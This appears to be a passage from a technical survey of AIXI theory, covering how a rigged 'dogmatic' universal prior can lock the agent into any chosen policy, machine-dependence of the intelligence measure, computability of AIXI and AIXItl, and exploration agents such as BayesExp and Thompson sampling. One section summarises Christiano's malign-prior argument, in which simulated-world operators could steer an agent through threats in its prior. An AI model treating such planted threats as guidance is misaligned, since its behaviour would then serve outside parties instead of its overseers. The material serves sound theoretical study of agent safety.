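One of the constructions applies to agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. A new machine $U'$ reads $m$ extra bits at the start of every program, one for each step of the agent's life. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the two actions at that step. It then passes the result to the rest of the program, which runs on the original machine $U$:

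$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \oplus s_{1:t})$$

Here $s_{1:m}$ are the extra bits, and $\oplus$ swaps the action wherever the bit is 1.

Both values of each extra bit have the same weight, so whichever action the agent takes, the program receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose that under every program on $U$, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives a reward of 0. On $U'$, both actions give an average reward of 0.5. The first reward shows whether the machine swapped the first action, but not whether it will swap the second, because each action has its own bit. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, so all of them are optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

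This machine seems contrived because, for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, every program must be more than 1,000 bits long, and the agent's controls would work normally from step 1,001 if it lived longer. Leike and Hutter point out that prediction has a similar weakness. A bound of $K(x)$ on the number of mistakes guarantees nothing about the first $m$ steps if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than $m$ bits.

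### The dogmatic prior: a threat the agent never tests

The other construction also works for endless lifetimes, and it makes one chosen policy the only optimal one:

1. Choose any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, such as always pulling the left of two levers.
2. Let $\rho$ be an environment that gives the same percepts as $\xi$, with the same probabilities, for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. From the first deviation on, it gives reward 0 for ever.
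3. Mix the two as above, with most of the weight on $\rho$.

A universal machine can do this with seven extra bits. If a program starts with seven zeros, the machine runs the rest of it normally. Otherwise it runs the rest with the threat added, so all reward stops once the agent departs from $\pi$. The unthreatened versions then have a share of $\varepsilon = 2^{-7} = 1/128$. Leike uses a construction of this kind in the thesis, pairing every environment with a version that includes the threat.

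Suppose the left lever really pays 0.3 each time and the right lever pays 1. After many pulls of the left lever, AIXI compares its options like this:

| | Threat real (weight 127/128) | Threat empty (weight 1/128) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling left | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pull right | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.008 |

The "at most 1" already includes any later gain from what the agent would learn. Even if $\xi$ assigned probability 1 to the right lever giving a reward of 1, pulling it would still look like a very bad choice to the agent.

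More experience does not help. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, its history $h$ has the same probability under $\rho$ and $\xi$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$w_\rho(h) = \frac{\tfrac{127}{128}\,\rho(h)}{\tfrac{127}{128}\,\rho(h) + \tfrac{1}{128}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{127}{128}$$

after one step or after a billion. A single pull of the right lever would settle the question, since any reward above 0 would reduce the weight of $\rho$ to zero. But that is the action the threat deters.

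In general, $\pi$'s action is the only optimal one under $\xi'$ after every history in which the agent has followed $\pi$ and $V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$. The agent may therefore leave $\pi$ only when it expects almost no further reward from following it. In an earlier example, the agent never tried one action because it might lead to a trap. Under the dogmatic prior, every action but one might lead to such a trap, after every history.

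AIXI can get stuck even when the true environment is very simple. In a bandit problem, it can get stuck on any lever with a non-zero average reward, and in an MDP, in any loop that gives some reward. Leike and Hutter also consider guessing the bits of a sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, a suitable dogmatic prior keeps AIXI's average reward at 1/3, whereas guessing by coin toss would average 1/2.

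An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes in this last case. Once $\xi$ has learned that $\pi$'s next guess will be wrong, following $\pi$ is worth almost nothing at that step, so the agent deviates. It receives a reward of 1, which removes the threat. But with a discount factor of 0.9, following $\pi$ is always worth about 0.30 or more, because the next correct guess is never more than three steps away.

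For a long-lived agent, a small enough $\varepsilon$ also brings AIXI's value as close as desired to that of $\pi$ in every environment. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the steps after the 44th carry less than 1% of the weight. There are only finitely many histories of up to 44 steps, and $\xi$ gives $\pi$ a positive value after each of them, so $\varepsilon$ can be set below the smallest of these values. AIXI then copies $\pi$ for at least 44 steps, and its value differs from $\pi$'s by less than 0.01. If the lifetime is finite, $\pi$ can be any deterministic policy, even an uncomputable one, because its actions fit in a finite table.

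The construction needs the class to include environments with traps. Hutter's self-optimising result for MDPs still holds with any positive weights, but Leike stresses that every environment in the agent's class must be such an MDP, not just the true one.

### What happens to the intelligence measure

AIXI is guaranteed the highest Legg–Hutter score only if the test uses the same universal mixture as AIXI. Otherwise, its score can be almost anywhere in the possible range.

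An agent that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score under $\xi$. Some computable policy comes arbitrarily close to that score by storing the agent's first few dozen actions in a table. A dogmatic prior for this policy makes AIXI follow it. An AIXI built on one universal prior can therefore score close to the minimum on a test built on another.

It is even easier to rig the test so that AIXI scores badly. Suppose AIXI's first action is L. The test can give weight 0.999 to an environment where starting with L leads to reward 0 forever and any other start leads to reward 1 forever, and the remaining 0.001 to $\xi$. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

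Any computable policy $\pi$, even one that does nothing, can also score close to the maximum. AIXI has the top score under the dogmatic prior for $\pi$, but it copies $\pi$ for so long that $\pi$ scores nearly the same.

Shane Legg and Joel Veness had already encountered this problem when they turned the measure into a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that there is no canonical universal machine. They expected very powerful agents such as AIXI to score well on any machine if the agents could first train on samples. That condition matters a great deal in the rigged test, because AIXI could have learned about L from a few samples. For weaker agents, the choice of machine matters in any case.

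### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal still holds for every universal prior, but only because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

To see why, take any policy $\pi$ and suppose that some rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The two must then choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Let the first such choice come at step $k$. Now build an environment that replays the percepts of that history up to step $k$. From then on, it gives reward 1 for ever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and reward 0 for ever if it takes any other. In this environment $\pi$ is ahead of the rival by

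$$\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}$$

which is 0.39 if they first differ at step 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. So the rival does not do at least as well everywhere, and $\pi$ is Pareto optimal.

The program for this environment stores only one finite history and one action, so it exists even if $\pi$ is uncomputable. Leike extends the proof to stochastic policies by rewarding an action that $\pi$ takes with higher probability than the rival does. The environment is also a POMDP with finitely many states, so every policy is Pareto optimal even in the much smaller class of finite-state POMDPs.

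### Why data correct a predictor but not an agent

Changing the machine raises the error bounds for prediction only by a constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory prove only theorems that hold for any choice of machine.

The dogmatic mixture $\xi'$ is no exception, and it predicts almost as well as $\xi$. It gives every series of percepts at least 1/128 of the probability that $\xi$ gives it. The bound on its total squared prediction error over an infinite sequence is therefore higher by at most $7\ln 2$, or about 4.9.

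The same factor applies to values, since every policy is worth at least 1/128 as much under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$. But this bound does not preserve the order of the policies. The value of the right lever can fall from 1 to 0.008 while that of the left lever stays at 0.3. The factor adds to a predictor's loss only once, and the addition is negligible when averaged over a long sequence. An agent, however, may have to act on the reversed order at its first step, and its action determines what data it gets next.

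The argument that data outweigh the prior relies on the next observation counting against a wrong hypothesis whenever its prediction differs from that of the true one. This always happens for a predictor, because the next bit arrives whatever the forecast was. If two hypotheses never disagree about the bits that arrive, a predictor loses nothing by confusing them.

AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. While it follows $\pi$, the environments with and without the threat give it the same percepts, so it never gets evidence against the threat. As with the safe and risky actions earlier, AIXI correctly estimates the value of the action it takes but never corrects its estimate for the other action. Here, it therefore receives 0.7 less reward per step than it could.

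### The search for a natural machine

Nobody would choose such a machine on purpose, and Leike and Hutter say that theirs should count as unnatural, but defining a natural machine is harder.

One could demand that the machine can imitate some ordinary reference machine $U$ with a short prefix, and that $U$ can imitate it with a short prefix too. Leike gives upper bounds on these lengths, up to constants in the last column:

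| Prior | Bits to run $U$ on the bad machine | Bits to run the bad machine on $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime $m$ | $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ |
| Dogmatic, policy $\pi$ | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ |
| Gödel | 0 | $K(U) + K(\text{arithmetic})$ |

The test would catch the indifference prior when the lifetime is long. It would hardly catch the dogmatic prior in the lever example, which needs seven bits in one direction and little more than a description of "always pull left" in the other. The test also measures everything relative to $U$, so someone still has to choose $U$.

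The Gödel prior in the last row leaves the time-limited AIXI*tl* with no policy to run. AIXI*tl* runs only policies whose claimed values it can prove correct. The altered machine first spends some time looking for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and every program has the same output as on $U$. But Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXI*tl* cannot verify any policy.

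In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another. He assigned each machine a probability of simulating each of the others, based on the length of the prefix required, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines. Machines with a high probability in that distribution would have counted as natural, but no such distribution exists.

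Other proposals bring in outside knowledge. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding for programs, and that an encoding is easier to defend as natural than a machine is. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) suggests using the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. Applying this would require knowing a good deal of physics, but the agent is supposed to start out not knowing what world it is in. The same paper reports that Solomonoff once found an objective universal machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information, and he thought a prior ought to be subjective.

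Even a machine that nobody designed to contain threats of this kind might contain them. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that some short programs may describe whole universes in which civilisations arise and simulate other worlds. An agent with a universal prior would then have to consider that it might be in such a simulation and that the simulation's operators might punish some of its actions.

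Cole Wyeth at first rejected the argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he accepts that it is not obviously flawed, but lists many conditions it needs. The simulating universe must be simple, must produce intelligent life fairly early and must have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other worlds. He guesses that the universal prior is probably harmless in practice, and also expects the hypothesis to lose weight as the interventions fail to occur. That expectation is weaker for threats to punish only disobedience, because an agent that obeys them gets no evidence against them.

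### Is the agent's caution irrational?

Wyeth also defends AIXI's behaviour under bad priors. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025), he argues that the choice of machine encodes knowledge about the world, and that an agent is right not to explore if it considers exploration too dangerous. He calls this "a reasonable feature not a bug".

This defence of the agent's reasoning is sound. Anyone who was 99% sure that the right lever would ruin everything should leave it alone, and if the threat were real, AIXI would do better than agents that pulled it. But the same defence also covers an agent that pulls the left lever for ever, one that walks in circles and one that gets two bits out of three wrong. Each of them acts optimally under some universal prior, as long as it keeps earning a little reward. So we can predict very little about what an agent will do from knowing only that it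 maximises expected reward under a universal prior.

Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the prior, and that no non-trivial, objective optimality result for it remains. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, accept that a bad universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and give the dogmatic prior as the main example.

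As a practical remedy, Wyeth suggests giving AIXI a suitable record of past actions and percepts before letting it act. In the lever example, a record of one rewarded pull of the right lever is enough to eliminate the threat. But this fails for a slightly different prior. Let $\pi$ be the policy that first repeats the recorded actions, whatever they are, and then always pulls the left lever. The dogmatic prior for $\pi$ agrees with the whole record because its threat starts only afterwards, so the record does not test this false belief and cannot correct it.

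### What added exploration can cure

If the problem is that AIXI never tries the right lever, one solution is to force it to explore. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) lists six kinds of agent proposed in response to AIXI's lack of exploration and its sensitivity to the prior. Some of them learn to act optimally, at least on average over time, whichever universal prior they start with. In the lever example, such an agent eventually pulls the right lever, receives a reward of 1 and never believes the threat again.

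However, the agent estimates that this pull lowers its expected value from 0.3 to less than 0.008. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such an agent has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the threat is real, the agent loses all future reward. It cannot tell beforehand whether the threat is real, because its percepts and beliefs are the same in both cases until that pull.

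The guarantees also hold only in the limit. An agent can meet them and still behave in any way for any finite number of steps, so a bad prior can determine what it does for an entire realistic lifetime.

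## 2000 to 2018: How far AIXI is from computable

Even with a well-chosen prior, no program can carry out AIXI's calculation. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves this for every universal machine, using an environment that runs a computable policy and rewards any action other than the one the policy chooses. For some uncomputable problems, a program can still produce guesses that eventually become right, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter worked out how far this is true of AIXI. Hutter had already proposed AIXI*tl*, a version that a computer could run in principle but that would need an enormous amount of computation.

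### Two obstacles

One obstacle is computing the probabilities in the mixture $\xi$. A computer can approximate them from below by running more and more programs, but because of the halting problem, there is no general way to determine how close the approximation is. A program that has produced no output for a billion steps may still produce some later.

Suppose the programs that have produced output so far contribute 0.50 to the value of pressing left and 0.45 to the value of pressing right. A program with weight 0.1 is still running. If it never produces output, left is better. If it eventually outputs a reward of 1 for pressing right and 0 for pressing left, the value of right rises to 0.55 and right is better.

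The other obstacle is ties between actions, which are a problem even if the agent knows the environment and can calculate every value to any accuracy. Calculating enough digits will show which of two different values is higher, but if the values are equal, the comparison never ends, even though either action would do.

The agent can't stop comparing after a while, because a tiny difference may still turn up. Suppose an environment shows the agent a program, and the agent must press A or B. If the program halts after $n$ steps with output A, pressing A gives a reward with probability $\tfrac12 + 2^{-n-1}$ and pressing B with probability $\tfrac12$. If the output is B, the two probabilities are swapped, and if the program never halts, both are $\tfrac12$. This environment is computable, because running the program for $n$ steps gives the probabilities to within $2^{-n}$.

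No computable policy is exactly optimal here. For any computable policy, we can write a program that runs the policy on the program's own description and outputs the other button. This program halts, so the policy has pressed the worse button. But a computable policy can easily come close to the optimum by running the displayed program for 20 steps and guessing if it has not halted, which loses less than a millionth of a reward.

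### AIXI*tl*: choosing among policies that prove their worth

Hutter proposed AIXI*tl* in April 2000, in the same report as AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains why the obvious approach, limiting the running time and length of the environment programs in $\xi$, is not enough. With length limit $l$, the agent would take about $2^l$ times as long as an exhaustive search in a known environment, and would only be guaranteed to perform as well as that search. An exhaustive search that finishes in a reasonable time plays chess very poorly.

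AIXI*tl* limits policies instead. The candidates are programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ computing steps per cycle. In each cycle, a candidate $p$ outputs an action and a number $w_k$, which is its estimate of the reward to expect from following it. Since a badly written candidate could output any number, AIXI*tl* accepts only those with a proof that they never overrate themselves:

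$$w_k \;\leq\; V_\xi^{p}(h_{<k}) \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ and every history } h_{<k}$$

Here Hutter leaves out the division by the probability of the past, which is the same for every policy. A program can then approximate the right-hand side from below. This makes such proofs possible, because a candidate can add up programs for a fixed time and output a total that is never too high.

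The algorithm works as follows:

1. Go through all strings of $l_P$ bits and keep each one that is a valid proof, in a chosen formal system, that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard programs longer than $l$ bits. If a remaining program takes more than $t$ steps in some cycle, stop it and set its rating for that cycle to 0.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the actual history and take the action of the one with the highest rating.

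Programs keep their working memory from one cycle to the next, so they need not start again each time.

There are about $2^l$ candidates, so each cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. A limit of 100 bits allows programs of about a dozen characters. If each ran for one second, a single processor would need about $4 \times 10^{22}$ years to choose one action. The proof search before the first action takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. This is typically far more, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. In his December 2000 paper, Hutter thought a direct implementation might work in toy environments. He also expected that it would be very difficult to remove the factor $2^l$ without giving up universality.

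### In what sense it beats other agents

Hutter proved that, after every history, the rating behind AIXI*tl*'s action is at least as high as the rating of any program that respects the limits on length and time and has a short enough proof.

This statement concerns programs' ratings, not their rewards. A brilliant chess program that rates itself 0 because it cannot justify its moves ranks below a mediocre one with a proven rating of 0.1. Hutter acknowledged this limitation. He doubted that a sophisticated program could find good actions without any process of justification, but conceded that the justification might not translate into an estimate of value.

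AIXI*tl* may also earn less reward than the winning program's rating. Suppose a program rates itself 0.6 because of a two-step plan, then rates itself 0 after the first step, which the rules allow. AIXI*tl* then switches to another program rated 0.1 and abandons the plan halfway. The comparison is also uneven, because AIXI*tl* uses about $2^l$ times as much computing time as the agents it beats.

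### Why it does not converge to AIXI

The December paper also stated that AIXI*tl* converges to AIXI as $t$ and $l$ grow, but this is not true in general. For a fixed proof length there are at most $2^{l_P}$ proofs, so beyond some point, raising the other two limits adds no new candidates. If the proof length grows as well, convergence depends on what the formal system can prove.

A proof system too weak to reason about programs verifies no candidates, which leaves AIXI*tl* with no action. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so even programs that overestimate their own value pass verification. Ordinary arithmetic also verifies no candidates on the machine behind the Gödel prior, however large the limits are, because it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding that consistency as an axiom would remove this obstacle, but a machine that searches for contradictions in the stronger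 system would recreate it.

A simpler method, which uses no proofs, approximates AIXI's calculation for as long as time allows and then takes the action that looks best. Whether its choices eventually become correct depends on how uncomputable AIXI is.

### Limit computability and the arithmetical hierarchy

A function $f$ is limit computable if some program $\phi$ produces a series of guesses that converges to the right answer:

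$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\phi(x,k) = f(x)$$

The halting problem is limit computable. We can start with the guess "never halts", run the program, and change the guess if the program halts. The guess changes at most once and is right in the end, but while it remains "never halts", we can't know whether it is final.

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". A program halts if there is a step at which it stops. Whether it halts on every input is a harder question, because for every input there must be such a step. The levels can also be described using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly tells whether any given ordinary program halts.

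| Level | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_1^0$ (computable) | A program that stops with the right answer | Is this number prime? |
| $\Delta_2^0$ (limit computable) | A program whose guesses converge to the right answer | Does this program halt? |
| $\Delta_3^0$ | The same, but the program can consult a halting oracle | Does this program halt on every input? |

An ordinary computer cannot approximate anything above the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter therefore require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, since it could not otherwise guide practical research.

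### Where AIXI stands

They obtained these levels for an endless life with discounting:

| Problem | Level |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prediction of the next symbol | $\Delta_2^0$ |
| Optimal policy in a known computable environment | $\Delta_2^0$ |
| Policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in that environment | $\Delta_1^0$ |
| AIXI | $\Delta_3^0$ |
| Policy within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's value | $\Delta_2^0$ |

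In a known computable environment, an agent that can accept a loss of $\varepsilon$ only has to evaluate the finite tree of possible futures up to an effective horizon, which it can do accurately enough in finite time. Exact optimality is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy because actions can tie in value. The agent can start with a default action and switch only when another proves strictly better, but it has no general way to determine whether it will have to switch later.

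AIXI is one level higher because its values can only be computed as limits of successive estimates. If two actions are equally good, their estimates may keep overtaking each other forever, so a procedure that always picks the action with the higher current estimate may never settle on either.

A small tolerance solves this. The agent changes its choice only when another action's estimate is ahead by more than half the tolerance. Once the estimates are accurate enough, every change brings an improvement of at least a fixed size, so the changes must stop. The agent can use tolerances of $\varepsilon/2$, $\varepsilon/4$, $\varepsilon/8$ and so on at successive steps, which keeps its total loss below $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter add that the tolerance can shrink to zero at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little by giving up exact optimality.

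*From AGI to ASI* accordingly describes AIXI as something algorithms can approximate, with guaranteed improvement as computing power grows. The steady improvement is in the lower bound on each policy's value before that value is divided by the probability of the past. But the recommended action can get worse before it gets better, and the agent has no general rule for when to stop.

For some universal machines, even a rough approximation of AIXI is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter mix $\xi$ with an environment that at some point refers the agent to a program. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 forever. After the other action, the environment runs the program and gives a reward of 1 forever once the program halts. If the program never halts, the agent receives no further percepts. They choose the weights so that the better action's value is higher by at least 1/8 whether or not the program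 halts. A policy within 1/9 of optimal must therefore take the second action if and only if the program halts, which no computable policy can do for every program.

Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* gives a way to speed up a slow but computable approximation. The method searches for proofs that another program always gives the same output as the original within a stated time, and runs the program with the lowest time bound found so far.

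### A correction to AIXI's value function

These results also required a change to the definition of value. Hutter's 2005 book defined it iteratively: take the total reward up to step $m$, average it over all percept sequences of that length, and let $m$ go to infinity. The recursive definition, which follows the Bellman equation, instead weights each reward by the probability of reaching it. For a policy that starts at step 1, the two are

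$$\text{iterative:}\quad \frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\big(\gamma_1r_1+\ldots+\gamma_mr_m\big)\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

$$\text{recursive:}\quad \frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:k}}\gamma_kr_k\,\nu(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})$$

Meulemans and colleagues note that the two differ only for semimeasures. If the percepts stop at step 10, the history has no continuation of length $m$ for any $m > 10$. The iterative formula includes only the rewards in histories that go on for ever, so it leaves out everything the agent earned in the first ten steps.

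This can lead to the wrong choice. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues for ever without any further reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

| First action | Iterative value | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1, then the end | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reward 0.01, then nothing for ever | 0.001 | 0.001 |

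An agent that maximises the iterative value takes the second action and collects a hundredth of the reward it could have had.

The iterative value is also harder to compute. Looking further ahead can only add to the total in the recursive formula, because no reward is negative, but in the iterative formula the total also falls whenever a program turns out to stop writing. Computing the iterative value therefore requires knowing which programs write forever, which is as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input. The iterative definition raises exact AIXI to $\Delta_4^0$ and an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy to $\Delta_3^0$, and for some machines the $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is provably not limit computable. A version of Solomonoff's prior that drops all programs with finite output has the same problem.

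Leike and Hutter's statement that AIXI is not limit computable depends on the iterative definition. For the recursive definition, they proved that exact AIXI is uncomputable and no higher than $\Delta_3^0$, which leaves open whether it is limit computable for some machines. For a fixed finite lifetime, both definitions give the levels shown for AIXI in the table.

Wyeth and Hutter later found that, for their general utility functions, treating missing probability as ignorance gives slightly better computability than treating it as death.

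### Variants that avoid endless programs

The computable variants of 2018 remove the obstacles by changing the class of environments and the prior. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, represents environments as programs in languages where every program always finishes its answer in each cycle. Typed lambda calculi, which underlie some functional programming languages, have this property.

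Every program must then eventually produce output, and $\xi$ becomes computable to any accuracy. Suppose only the next reward matters, and programs with 95% of the weight contribute 0.60 to one action's value and 0.30 to another's. The programs not yet run can add at most 0.05 to either value, so the agent can stop and take the first action. It needs no limit on program length, since it runs longer programs only when the shorter ones don't determine which action is better.

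Katayama prevents ties by reducing each program's weight by a tiny random fraction, for example at most $2^{-64}$. Two actions then have exactly the same value with probability 0, so every comparison ends with probability 1. The calculations use exact real arithmetic, which produces each number digit by digit and never revises a digit. If a deadline arrives before a comparison ends, the agent can choose among the actions that are best according to the digits so far.

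In comparing the new agent with AIXI*tl*, Katayama describes AIXI*tl* as limiting the length and running time of candidate environments, but Hutter's algorithm applies these limits to policies. The description fits the simpler time-limited mixture that Hutter set aside. The new agent does cover more environments than that mixture, because a typed language can simulate a Turing machine with any fixed time limit.

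It still covers fewer worlds than AIXI, since no language of this kind can express every program that always halts. Katayama considers the smaller class sufficient because the real world can carry out a long computation over many cycles, and there is no reason to require it to finish an arbitrary one within a single cycle. The time per action is finite but has no fixed bound, and the agent still has to simulate a great many worlds before each move. MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent that Veness and colleagues ran on real tasks, avoids this computational burden by using context trees instead of general programs.

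## 2012 to 2021: Exploring enough to learn, and what it risks

A Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring before it has found the best action, and a bad prior can keep it from ever trying that action. From 2012, researchers designed agents that explore more and proved that these agents learn to act well. Later work showed that such exploration can be dangerous.

The earlier lever example, reduced to two candidate environments, helps to compare these agents. The left lever gives a reward of 0.3 in both environments. In the first, which has weight 127/128, pulling the right lever ends all reward. In the second, which is the true environment, the right lever always gives a reward of 1. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls left for ever.

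### Optimism: acting on the best remaining hypothesis

Sunehag and Hutter proposed an optimistic agent in 2012. It picks the candidate environment with the highest optimal value, regardless of its weight, and follows the policy that is optimal there. If a percept contradicts the candidate, the agent discards that candidate and picks again. In the lever example, the agent pulls the right lever at once.

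For a finite class of $N$ deterministic environments, a short argument limits the agent's mistakes. The agent's current candidate has at least as high an optimal value as the true environment, because the agent always picks the highest. If nothing contradicts the candidate for one effective horizon $H(\varepsilon)$, the agent really receives the rewards it expected over that time, so it falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon$. Larger shortfalls can therefore occur only in the last $H(\varepsilon)$ steps before a contradiction. There are at most $N-1$ contradictions, which gives at most

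$$(N-1)\,H(\varepsilon)$$

bad steps. With 1,000 candidates, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the horizon is 22 steps, so the agent makes at most about 22,000 of them.

If the class is infinite, the agent may never run out of candidate environments that promise high reward. After a thousand useless presses of a button, there is still an environment in which press 1,001 leads to reward 1 forever. An optimistic agent therefore has to add candidates from an infinite class gradually. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* reports that optimistic agents are weakly asymptotically optimal, but only in a restricted set of environments.

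### How learning time grows with the number of candidates

In a random environment, one disappointing reward may just be bad luck. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, gave a finite-time bound for this case. Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), also starts with $N$ candidates, and it repeats these steps:

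1. Among the policies that are optimal for some remaining candidate, find the one whose value differs most between two remaining candidates.
2. If the difference is large, follow that policy for one effective horizon and compare the reward with what each of the two candidates predicted.
3. If the difference is small, take one step of the optimal policy for the first remaining candidate.
4. Discard a candidate once its prediction errors add up to more than chance can plausibly explain.

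The agent loses little reward in step 3, because each policy it might choose then has nearly the same value under all the remaining candidates. Algorithms for MDPs test their models by counting transitions. MERL can't do this because histories never recur, so it compares total rewards instead.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, and with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of steps on which MERL falls short by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order of

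$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

This bound resembles the one for finite MDPs, with the number of candidates in place of the number of state-action pairs. For 1,000 candidates, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first factor is a million. The constants and logarithms in the proof raise the full bound to more than $10^{14}$ steps.

Lattimore and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can avoid the factor $N$ in general. Suppose there are $N$ actions and $N$ environments, and in each environment a different action is slightly better than the rest. The agent learns nothing about the other actions by trying one, so it has to test each many times. There are about a million programs of 20 bits, so even a class of very simple environments can be too large for this guarantee to be useful.

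The bound is far too pessimistic for more structured classes. The number of candidates needed to cover all MDPs with a given number of states grows exponentially with the number of states. Algorithms designed for MDPs need a number of steps that grows at most quadratically with the number of states, because each observed transition is evidence against many candidates at once.

The result extends to an infinite class if finitely many groups of environments cover it and, within each group, every policy has nearly the same value after every history. The class of all computable environments has no such cover, and no single bound holds for it. The earlier example of an action that may start to give reward at some unknown step shows why no bound holds. If the agent tests the action only a limited number of times, the rewards may start after the last test, and the agent then fails forever. An agent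 that keeps testing will exceed any fixed bound on mistakes if the action never gives reward.

### Exploring for information: BayesExp

In an infinite class, the agent needs some way to decide which tests are still worth making. One measure is the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects its beliefs to change if it follows a policy $\pi$ for a while:

$$V_{\mathrm{IG}}^{\pi}(h) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu(h)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\nu^\pi,\,\xi^\pi \mid h\big)$$

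The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how much candidate $\nu$ and the mixture $\xi$ differ in their predictions of what $\pi$ will lead to. The result equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. In the lever example, pulling the left lever gains no information, because both candidates predict 0.3. A single pull of the right lever shows which candidate is correct, but it gains only about 0.066 bits because the agent is already almost sure of the answer.

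An agent could instead seek percepts that are hard to predict. Leike notes that such an agent gets distracted by noise. It would watch coin tosses forever, even if all candidates agreed that the coin is fair and the tosses therefore had no information gain.

Lattimore's 2013 thesis combined information seeking with AIXI in an agent called BayesExp. The agent uses a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that shrinks slowly towards zero. If any policy's expected information gain exceeds the threshold, the agent follows the most informative policy for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise, it takes one Bayes-optimal step. In the lever example, it pulls right once the threshold falls below 0.066 bits.

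The agent's initial uncertainty limits how much it can learn, and therefore how often it explores. If its prior has an entropy of 100 bits and the threshold has not fallen below 0.01, it can expect at most 10,000 exploration phases. With a discount factor of 0.9, each phase lasts at most 44 steps, so the agent can expect to spend at most 440,000 steps exploring. In general, this bound for the first $t$ steps is proportional to $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$. If it grows more slowly than $t$, the fraction of steps spent exploring tends to zero, and BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal.

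These are averages over the prior. In a particular environment with prior weight $w_\mu$, the expected number of phases can be up to $1/w_\mu$ times larger, which is about a million times for $w_\mu = 2^{-20}$.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling needs no measure of information. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems, and Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested it for general environments in 2010. Their proof required a finite class and strong conditions on how the agent's beliefs develop. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, removed these conditions. Their agent repeats three steps:

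1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random, with probability equal to its current weight $w_\rho(h_{<t})$.
2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

As in BayesExp, $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks towards zero, so the agent follows each draw for a slightly larger share of the discount weight than the one before. In the lever example, the agent draws the environment without the threat with probability 1/128 each time. It therefore takes 128 draws on average before it pulls the right lever, or about 2,800 steps if each draw lasts 22 steps.

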